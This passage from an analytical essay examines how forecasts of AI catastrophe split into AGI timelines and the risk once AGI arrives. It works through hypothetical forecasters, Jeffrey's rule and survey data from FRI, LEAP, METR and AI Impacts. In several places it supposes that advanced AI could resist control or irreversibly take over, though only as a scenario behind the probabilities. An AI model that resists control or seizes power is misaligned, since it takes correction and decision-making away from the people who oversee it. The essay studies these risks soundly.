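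They may also disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that he doesn't expect biological humans to be making all the important decisions a million years from now, with or without AI, and he questioned whether losing that role is something to worry about. Besiroglu thought that a gradual, peaceful shift of power to AI could leave people much richer. Patel answered that peace might only mean that humans were hopelessly outmatched and had settled for meagre concessions. Erdil's expectations could imply a fairly high conditional risk if permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, as it does under Ord's definition, but a much lower one if a catastrophe requires mass death. His timelines would be the same under either definition.

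## Does the date of arrival change the conditional risk?

Nora, another invented forecaster, expects AGI in the 2080s. When she estimates the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, she mostly pictures a world that has had half a century to prepare. Using her figure to predict what she would think about AGI in 2030 means applying it to a world she barely considered. A single P(D|T) is an average over every date on which T could happen, weighted by how likely the forecaster finds each date.

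### A sum over arrival dates

To see what goes into the average, we can divide the time before the horizon into periods and treat arrival in each one as a separate event. If T₁ is arrival in the first period, T₂ arrival in the second, and so on, then:

P(D) = P(T₁) × P(D|T₁) + P(T₂) × P(D|T₂) + … + remainder

Nora's horizon is 2100, and she sees no risk from worlds without AGI.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does | Contribution |
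|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 2041–2070 | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| 2071–2100 | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8% |

Her timeline factor is 80% and her conditional risk is 8/80, or 10%. If she became certain that AGI would arrive by 2100 but kept the relative probabilities of the three periods the same, her estimate would rise only from 8% to 10%. If she became certain that it would arrive by 2040, her estimate would rise to 40%, with no change in her views about the danger in each period.

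Nora's timeline share, which covers only her doubt that AGI will arrive by 2100, is 9%, so her estimate doesn't count as mainly due to timelines. If we also count her doubt that AGI will arrive early, by measuring from the 40% risk she gives for the first period, timing accounts for 64% of her estimate's distance below certainty. A forecaster who put the risk at 10% in every period would have the same timeline factor, conditional risk and total as Nora, but their risk would stay at 10% however early AGI came. We can tell the two forecasters apart only from their separate figures for each period.

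### More years, or more dangerous years

Nora's risk for the first period is eight times her risk for the last. This is partly because AGI built in 2030 has 70 years to cause a catastrophe before 2100, while AGI built in 2085 has only 15. She may also expect each year after an early arrival to be more dangerous than each year after a late one.

Hazard rates can separate the effect of more years at risk from the effect of more danger per year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, defines the hazard as the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The same formula works with yearly hazards. Nora's 5% for arrival in 2085 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.34% a year for 15 years. The same hazard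 for 70 years would give 21%. To reach her 40% for arrival in 2030, the hazard would have to be about 0.73% a year. The extra years therefore raise the risk from 5% to 21%, and the further rise to 40% implies that she thinks each year would be about twice as dangerous if AI arrived in 2030.

This calculation assumes that the danger continues for as long as AGI exists. McAleese instead uses a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes, accumulate for as long as the world stays vulnerable to them, while step risks come all at once, during or just after a dangerous event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk because he expects it either to cause a catastrophe soon or to be aligned and powerful enough to prevent later ones. If he is right, 15 years is plenty of time for any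 such catastrophe to happen, and Nora's figures differ because she thinks early AGI is much more dangerous.

Gan includes both kinds of hazard. Running a model of a given ability adds some hazard every month, while training a more capable one adds hazard for each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. Slower development therefore increases the first kind, because the same gains take more months, and doesn't by itself reduce the second.

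Forecasters could remove the effect of extra years by estimating the risk within a fixed period after arrival, such as 30 years, whatever the arrival date. The 2022 survey didn't include this question, but the superforecasters' estimate of the conditional risk of extinction was three times as high by 2200 as by 2100. This suggests they weren't thinking mainly of a step risk.

### Why early arrival could be more dangerous

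The simplest argument that earlier arrival raises the risk is that people would have done less safety research by then. McAleese thinks the risk might have been 90% or more if someone had created superintelligence before any alignment work, and he puts it at 50% for superintelligence created in 2022, after a little such work. He guesses that each further year of research removes about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. By these estimates, the risk is 42% for arrival in 2030, 22% for 2050 and close to zero by 2072. Someone who accepted them and expected superintelligence in 2067 would put the conditional risk at 5%. If they came to expect it in 2027 instead, they would put the risk at 45%, without changing their mind about how hard alignment is.

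McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the straight line is a compromise between several effects. Researchers probably solve the easiest problems first, which would make the risk fall quickly and then more slowly. But the number of researchers may grow, and their work should become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because they will be more certain about which methods it will use.

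Early arrival also limits which safety methods are available. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats very capable AGI before 2030 as plausible and concludes that developers need safety measures they could put in place at any time. A research programme that needs 30 years to produce results might help if AGI arrives in Nora's 2080s, but not if it arrives in 2030.

Governments and other institutions would have less time too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a global halt and says that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race but might not be enough.

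Some recent work suggests that even one year could matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance that it irreversibly takes over. Limits on how much risk companies may run lower that chance to about 40%. In a scenario Gan builds from such figures, a lab first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. The risk falls to 8% at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works.

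However, the 75% is an illustration, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The 8% follows if safety research works well enough, and it also depends on how the lab uses the delay. If all the computing power went to serving customers, a year's delay would add a year of exposure to existing models and little knowledge about making them safe.

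Extra time may be most valuable late in AI development. The AI Futures Project argues that a late month is much more valuable than an early one, partly because more capable AI can help with alignment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists but before it is widely deployed, since researchers can then test the actual system instead of its predecessors. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out.

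If Bostrom is right, Nora's 50 years of preparation are worth less than they seem. AGI that arrives in 2030 and is carefully tested for a year could be safer than AGI that arrives in 2080 and is deployed immediately. But he also expects moderate progress before AGI exists, and 50 years of that could still add up to more progress than one very good year.

### Why early arrival could be safer

The main argument on the other side concerns the "hardware overhang" McAleese describes, in which powerful chips are already cheap and plentiful when someone works out how to build superintelligence. More organisations could then afford to build it, including small ones without safety teams, and governments would find it harder to coordinate them. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer. If superintelligence arrives while still extremely expensive, only a few large and visible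 companies can build it.

An overhang could also make progress more sudden. Bostrom warns that if a pause stops AI development while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI might advance explosively when the pause ends. People would then have less chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

AGI that arrives early would also probably resemble the systems researchers have already studied. McAleese notes that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short. By the 2080s, developers might be using methods that make most of today's safety research obsolete.

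These arguments depend on why AGI would arrive late. If it needs far more computing power than anyone can afford today, there may be little spare hardware when it arrives, and few organisations able to build it. If it is late because people are missing a crucial idea, chips will keep accumulating until someone finds that idea, which could then spread quickly to many developers. Some participants in the 2022 tournament expected AGI to need such a breakthrough. They have less reason than other people with long timelines to assume that late AGI would be safe, since much of the safety research done before the breakthrough might not apply to the AGI that follows.

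McAleese thinks companies could avoid the danger of an overhang by buying as much hardware as possible now. But he warns that this could easily do more harm than good, because it might bring superintelligence forward and leave less time for alignment research. He suggests that slowing hardware progress might be better, because it would keep the number of developers small without losing research time, though he admits it would be difficult.

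Some arguments for early arrival have no bearing on P(D|T), so a person can accept them and still think that early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. McAleese points out that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so building it sooner might reduce total existential risk even if it made an AI catastrophe more likely. Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately would increase their average life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

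### Supposing, learning and seeing evidence

A forecaster might set the timeline factor near one by supposing that AGI arrives by 2040, learning that it has arrived, or seeing evidence that makes its arrival by then very likely. Each can lead to a different estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Survey questions ask respondents to suppose that AGI arrives by a certain date. To answer for 2040, Nora sets aside the futures in which AGI comes later or not at all, and reports the 40% from the first row of her table. According to the standard Bayesian account of belief, she should give the same figure if she later learns that AGI has arrived by 2040, provided she learns nothing else relevant.

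People don't always behave this way. In an experiment by Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, 60 students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, particular states in the 1992 US presidential election. Some first saw on a website that he had won or lost another state. Others only supposed the same result, and a third group estimated the chance without any such information. The average estimates were:

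- 64% for students who learned the other result
- 53% for students who supposed it
- 51% for students who did neither

Supposing the result had almost no effect. In two further experiments, with decks of cards, supposing and learning led to the same average answer, but the students who only supposed were less accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed what they are supposing.

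Election guesses by small groups of students are weak evidence about experienced forecasters. Still, a similar failure of imagination could partly explain why assuming AGI did not seem to change the superforecasters' median extinction estimate in the 2022 survey. If so, AGI's actual arrival would raise their estimates more than assuming it did.

In practice, anyone who learns that AGI has arrived also learns something about how it arrived. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, shows why this matters with an example about coins. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If you learn this from a sign that someone holds up whenever there is at least one head, the chance that both landed heads is one in three. If instead you see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air behind a curtain, the chance is one in two.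 What you should believe therefore depends on how you learned that at least one coin landed heads.

Likewise, a forecaster who learns that AGI has arrived would probably also learn who built it, how suddenly it improved and whether it resisted control. If it had already existed for two years, they would know that it hadn't yet caused a catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks of AGI as a step risk might then believe that much of the danger had passed, and could give a much lower estimate than when they only supposed that AGI would arrive.

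### Jeffrey's rule

Evidence usually makes AGI more likely without making it certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this kind of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule with his example of a racehorse called Mudrunner. A gambler who believes that Mudrunner runs exceptionally well on muddy ground sees dark clouds and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, and therefore that Mudrunner will win. But the clouds don't change how likely the horse is to win on a muddy course or a dry one.

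For AI catastrophe, Jeffrey's rule is:

new P(D) = new P(T) × old P(D|T) + new P(not T) × old P(D|not T)

Only the timeline factor and its complement change. Ruth's estimate followed this rule when AI progress sped up.

Jeffrey's rule requires rigidity, which means that the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) states a theorem that Jeffrey's formula and the rigidity condition are equivalent. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical AI, describes how rigidity can fail. A new scan or blood test may change only how likely a patient is to have a disease, but it can also change how dangerous the disease would be if they had it. For example, a scan that suggests cancer might also show that it has spread.

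Nora's table shows that rigidity can fail even if the evidence is only about dates. Suppose rapid progress leads her to give AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, 25% between 2041 and 2070, and 10% between 2071 and 2100. Her timeline factor rises from 80% to 95%. If we kept her conditional risk at 10%, her new estimate of catastrophe would be 9.5%. But summing over arrival dates gives 24% + 5% + 0.5%, or 29.5%. Her conditional risk has risen to 31%, because AGI now comes early in most of the futures where it arrives.

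Jeffrey's rule still works here if we apply it to each period instead of to T as a whole, since Nora hasn't changed her mind about the risk in any of them. This is another reason to ask forecasters for a figure for each period, because nobody could have predicted from the 10% average alone that her estimate would more than triple.

### Evidence that changes both factors

Evidence about how AI is progressing can change the conditional risk for other reasons too. Suppose two forecasters, Tess and Karl, each give a 30% chance that current methods are enough for AGI and a 70% chance that it needs a breakthrough. Both put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 90% if current methods are enough and 20% if it needs a breakthrough, so each has a timeline factor of 41%.

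Tess thinks AGI from current methods would be safer because researchers have studied similar systems. Karl thinks it would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to prepare. Then models built with current methods start doing most of the research at a leading AI company, and both forecasters raise their estimates from 30% to 80%.

| | Tess | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if AGI comes from current methods | 10% | 30% |
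| Risk if AGI comes from a breakthrough | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050, before and after | 41% → 76% | 41% → 76% |
| Conditional risk, before and after | 17% → 11% | 23% → 29% |
| Estimate of catastrophe, before and after | 6.9% → 8.4% | 9.5% → 22% |
| New estimate if the conditional risk had stayed fixed | 12.8% | 17.6% |

The same news nearly doubles both forecasters' timeline factors, but it raises Tess's estimate by only about a fifth and more than doubles Karl's. Before the news, current methods led to AGI in about two thirds of the futures where it arrived by 2050. Afterwards, they do in 95%, so each forecaster's conditional risk moves toward the risk they gave for that route. Keeping the old conditional risk would make Tess's new estimate too high and Karl's too low.

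*Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) argues that rigidity can fail in this way when a change in one belief gives a person reason to change a conditional belief. It therefore treats Jeffrey's rule as an aid to judgment instead of a rule of inference that always applies. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) proves that the rule is guaranteed to work only if the process that produces the evidence meets a further condition. AI companies could easily violate that condition by publicising their successes and staying quiet about their failures.

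David Wallace's review of Carlsmith's argument is a real example of two linked factors, because his views on how AI gets its goals may lower both. If ordinary training turned out to be enough to produce APS systems, both factors would probably have to rise. Updating by Jeffrey's rule would raise only his timeline factor, so his new estimate would probably be too low.

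## What do low estimates become when advanced AI is assumed or expected soon?

Some real forecasters have been in much the same position as Tess and Karl. Researchers have asked several groups to assume that advanced AI arrives, and have collected new forecasts from others after AI progressed faster than most people expected. The typical low estimate rises when people assume advanced AI, but it stays fairly low. It is harder to tell how estimates of catastrophe change when people only come to expect advanced AI sooner, because the later surveys mostly asked different people.

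### Machine-learning researchers who assumed human-level AI

The largest group answered an AI Impacts survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. Some of the survey's questions about danger assume that advanced AI arrives, and some set a deadline.

One question asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", or AI that can outperform humans at every task, "will at some point exist". They divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, so about three in five gave it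 less than 10%.

These estimates already assume that human-level AI will arrive "at some point", and half of the researchers still put the risk at 5% or less. Becoming surer that it will arrive therefore can't push their estimates past 5%. But "at some point" could mean 2035 or 2300, and a researcher who thinks early arrival is more dangerous might give a higher figure if the question specified 2030.

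In answer to another question, researchers estimated how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question neither assumed human-level AI nor set a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered. Since the median is the same as when respondents assumed human-level AI, the typical researcher seems to have lowered their estimate little, if at all, for the chance that such AI never comes. This is only a rough reading, because the two questions describe different outcomes and people tend to give round numbers. Someone whose estimate should have fallen from 5% to 4% may well have written 5% both times.

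*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version of the extinction question with a 100-year deadline. Adding the deadline lowers the mean by only a ninth, which is about 6% of the distance between 14.4% and 100% on a log scale. But the mean mostly reflects the more worried respondents. If ten people give 1% and two give 90%, the mean is about 16%, and the ten could all change their minds about timelines without moving it much.

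People who expect human-level AI soon tend to see more danger in it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey in which about half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. About three quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from it more than a 10% chance, roughly twice the share of machine-learning researchers who gave at least 10%. Both groups were assuming human-level AI, so doubt about whether it will arrive can't explain the difference. The forecasters may think early arrival is more dangerous, or people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Epoch AI found that respondents with short and long timelines predicted 2025 AI progress about equally well, so their accuracy doesn't help decide who is right about the danger.

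*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. The survey also found that 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 37% that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Agreement that AGI is too far away was highly correlated with other beliefs in the survey, so many of the 42% probably have a second reason for their low estimates, which they would still have if AGI arrived next year.

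### Assuming that progress speeds up

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a more specific assumption. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI that automates AI research would speed up progress, and what would happen to society if it did.

They measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability for this was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

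The experts and superforecasters came much closer when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Most of their disagreement about speed apparently came from disagreement about what AI would soon be able to do.

The experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on the consequences. Both groups estimated the probability of four extreme events, with examples such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

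METR describes the relative increases as similar in the two groups, which roughly limits how high the superforecasters' estimates can have gone. An estimate that starts above 18% can't rise more than about 5.6-fold without passing 100%, and a similar rise from below 0.5% ends below 3%. So the superforecasters' estimates probably stayed in the low single digits at most, even when they assumed AI was progressing several times faster.

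The superforecasters' lower probability of acceleration can't account for much of the gap either. The groups' estimates of the extreme events differ at least 36-fold, but their estimates of a threefold acceleration differ only 2.5-fold. Even if the extreme events could result only from such an acceleration, that difference would explain no more than about a quarter of the gap on a log scale.

But the forecasters disagreed about whether the assumed threefold acceleration meant that AGI had arrived. The experts generally thought it did, while the superforecasters were split, so the assumption did not remove all of their doubts about AGI's arrival. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. We can't tell how much each doubt contributed.

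There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians considerably. The events are also much milder than extinction, and doubling energy use might even be beneficial. The superforecasters' low figures therefore show doubt that society would change abruptly at all, which is much broader than doubt about AI takeover.

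### Experts who assumed rapid progress by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have much larger samples. In May and June 2026, the institute asked panel members how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered assuming slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and assuming rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

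Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for these two worlds, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians with no assumption about progress:

| AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
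| Assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's headline finding is that rapid progress means about five times as much risk as slow progress. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve. Comparing rapid progress with no assumption about pace is more useful here, because it shows what the experts' actual estimates would become. Their estimate would roughly triple for 2030 and double for 2100. On a log scale, the increase covers between a fifth and a quarter of the distance to certainty at all three dates, and the experts' other doubts account for the rest.

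Some of those other doubts concern the size of the catastrophe. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their other forecasts fit this view, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

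The experts' median estimate for the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 10% with no assumption about AI progress and 15% assuming rapid progress. The risk from AI rose by the same five percentage points, so the experts didn't expect rapid progress to make other catastrophes less likely overall.

The three rows of the table are also roughly consistent with one another. In an earlier wave, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert put rapid progress by 2030 at 23% and slow progress at 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. For the overall risk by 2100 to be 5%, the in-between futures would need a risk of about 4.4%, and that falls plausibly between 2% and 10%. Suppose the panel then came to think rapid progress had an even chance, and left the risk in each kind of future alone. Jeffrey's rule would take its estimate from 5% to about 6.8%. (Readers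 of *Introducing LEAP* disputed whether the 23% and 28% are really probabilities, so this is only a sketch.)

### Arriving at all and arriving early

A few weeks before the risk questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

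With a timeline factor of 80%, doubt about whether AGI will arrive this century can't lower the experts' estimate for 2100, which is 5%, by much. Dividing 5% by 80% gives a ceiling of about 6% on the conditional risk, and a timeline share of 7%. Yet the experts gave 10% when they assumed rapid progress by 2030, so the extra four points must have another source. The AI in that scenario arrives early, which leaves more years for a catastrophe and less time to prepare. It is also more capable than the AGI definition requires, since it matches people at physical work.

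Doubt about arrival matters more for 2050. An 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Dividing the experts' 2% by 40% gives a ceiling of 5% on their estimate if AGI arrives by then, the same figure they gave when they assumed rapid progress. Doubt about arrival could therefore explain the whole increase for 2050, though the timeline share is only 23%.

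### What a fixed conditional risk would have predicted

AI timelines are now much shorter than in 2022, so estimates of catastrophe should have risen if people's views of the danger had stayed the same. Experts in both the 2022 existential risk tournament and the 2026 panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so we can compare their medians.

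| | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, by the main survey's definition | 20% by 2070 | about 60% by 2065 |
| Others agree that AGI exists by 2100 | 87% (Bostrom) | 80% (most of the panel) |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 5% |

(The 60% multiplies the median chance of AGI by the 75% chance that it comes by 2065 if it comes at all. The 2026 definition of AGI appears in both of the first two rows.)

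In the first row, the timeline factor has about tripled. If two fifths of the 2022 experts' 12% came from worlds without AGI by 2070, as their extinction answers suggested, the total would have risen to about 24% had the conditional risk stayed the same. In the second row, the timeline factor has barely changed, so with the same conditional risk the total would have been about 11%. The 2026 experts gave 5%, less than half of the lower prediction.

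The estimates for 2030 have fallen least, even though the 2026 estimates cover fewer than five years and the 2022 estimates covered more than eight. Per remaining year, the 2026 experts' estimate of the risk is about 50% higher than the 2022 experts'. The later panel is therefore somewhat more worried about the next few years, but much less worried about the rest of the century.

When the test for AGI is whether others agree that it exists, the ceiling on the conditional risk fell from 14% to 6%. The two figures come from different groups of experts, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried because the AI of 2026 behaved better than they had feared.

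### Different people and different questions

The tournament had about 30 AI experts, drawn from a pool in which many people already had links to the movement most concerned about AI risk. LEAP's panel is more varied. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in late summer 2025 included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. A panel like this would probably have given a figure below 12% in 2022 too, and the decline might be due entirely to the change of panel.

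Who is surveyed can affect the results more than anything else about a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk to a close variant of AI Impacts' extinction question with no time limit. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among machine-learning researchers. The paper attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend and to differences between the two populations, but also mentions a small change in wording, the use of ranges for answers, and two years of AI progress.

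The definition of AGI also changed. The 2022 survey's AGI could replace all human labour, or transform the world as much as if it had. LEAP's AGI only has to do non-physical work. It is therefore easier to reach, which raises the timeline factor, and less powerful, which should lower the conditional risk. Someone whose opinions hadn't changed could have given a higher timeline factor and a lower conditional risk in 2026 than in 2022.

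Some people may also have revised both their timelines and their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives, for good reasons. A forecaster might now expect AGI 20 years sooner because progress has been faster, but consider it less risky because governments now take the subject more seriously, a reason some participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave. The two changes could cancel out in the forecaster's new overall estimate.

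One LEAP comparison follows the same people over time. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and about twice as much for superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had also underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

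So at least some forecasters with low expectations have raised them, and the panel's superforecasters now give AI a 31.5% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040. But the scale measures how much AI matters, whether for good or ill, so an AI that cured most diseases would score as highly as one that killed most people. A higher score alone doesn't show whether the conditional risk is high or low.

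### The superforecasters of 2026

The tournament's superforecasters, whose estimates were the lowest in 2022, put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and those who answered the later survey put AGI by 2070 at 13%. LEAP's superforecasters now give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047. If two fifths of the 2.13% was remainder and the conditional risk stayed fixed, the total should now be at least 4.5%. If Bostrom's verdict is instead used to decide whether AGI has arrived, the chance of AGI by 2100 rose only from 75% to 80%, and the total should be about 2.3%.

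The institute's summary of the 2026 risk questions gives only experts' medians for the large AI catastrophe, so it can't be used to test either prediction. For smaller disasters, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. Forecasters who answer this way don't think AI will be too weak or arrive too late to do serious harm. If they still give low estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity, that suggests they doubt the harm would reach that scale.

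### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. The dashboard uses the median of four leading models. Its first figures for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These are higher than the LEAP experts' medians at every date, and more than twice as high for 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

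The dashboard also tests how the forecasts respond to faster progress. Each model predicts the best score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then forecasts the chance of catastrophe assuming that the score is at the 75th percentile of that prediction, which means faster progress than its median prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this assumption multiplied the forecast for 2030 by 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

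This resembles real news about AI more closely than an instruction to assume AGI does, since news usually comes as a better benchmark score. But it is uncertain how much weight the result deserves, because the 1.42 is an answer to a conditional question. Although an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's main forecasting benchmark in July 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

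### The shorter timelines of November 2026

The largest recent changes in published timelines came from people who were already worried. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the one with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

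The AI Futures Project's dates need adjusting before they can serve as a timeline factor. The November forecast excludes a substantial deliberate slowdown, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already explained that the group's forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who accepts the dates but gives governments a 30% chance of stopping the race would need to lower the forecast probabilities to account for that chance before using them as P(T).

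Forecast dates can also change for reasons unrelated to how AI is progressing. In December 2025 the same group had pushed back its median for the full automation of coding by about three to five years compared with *AI 2027*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that change came more from improvements to the group's model than from new evidence. The November revision relied more on evidence, mainly an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

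Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who are both associated with the project, gave risk figures years earlier when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 65%. His timeline share was above one half, which implies a conditional risk of more than 80%, so certainty about timelines would raise his estimate by between about a quarter and a half. It would raise Lifland's estimate from 30% to 46%, given his timeline factor of 65%. These calculations use old answers, and either reviewer could since have changed their mind about alignment or about how governments will respond.

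Moving the median forecast for advanced AI from 2031 to 2028 has little effect on an estimate of catastrophe by 2100, because a forecaster with a median of 2031 already thinks advanced AI will very probably arrive by the end of the century. Suppose the revision raises their timeline factor from 95% to 97%. A 10% estimate of catastrophe by 2100 would then become 10.2%. For catastrophe by 2030, the same revision might raise the timeline factor from 45% to 65%, which would increase the estimate by almost half.

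If the forecaster's estimate for 2100 rises much more than this after such a revision, they must think AI is more dangerous if it arrives in 2028 than in 2031, or the news must have changed their view of the danger in some other way. Only sceptics who give advanced AI a low chance even by 2100 still have room for a large increase, and the 2026 panel's medians suggest that this is no longer the typical view among experts or superforecasters.
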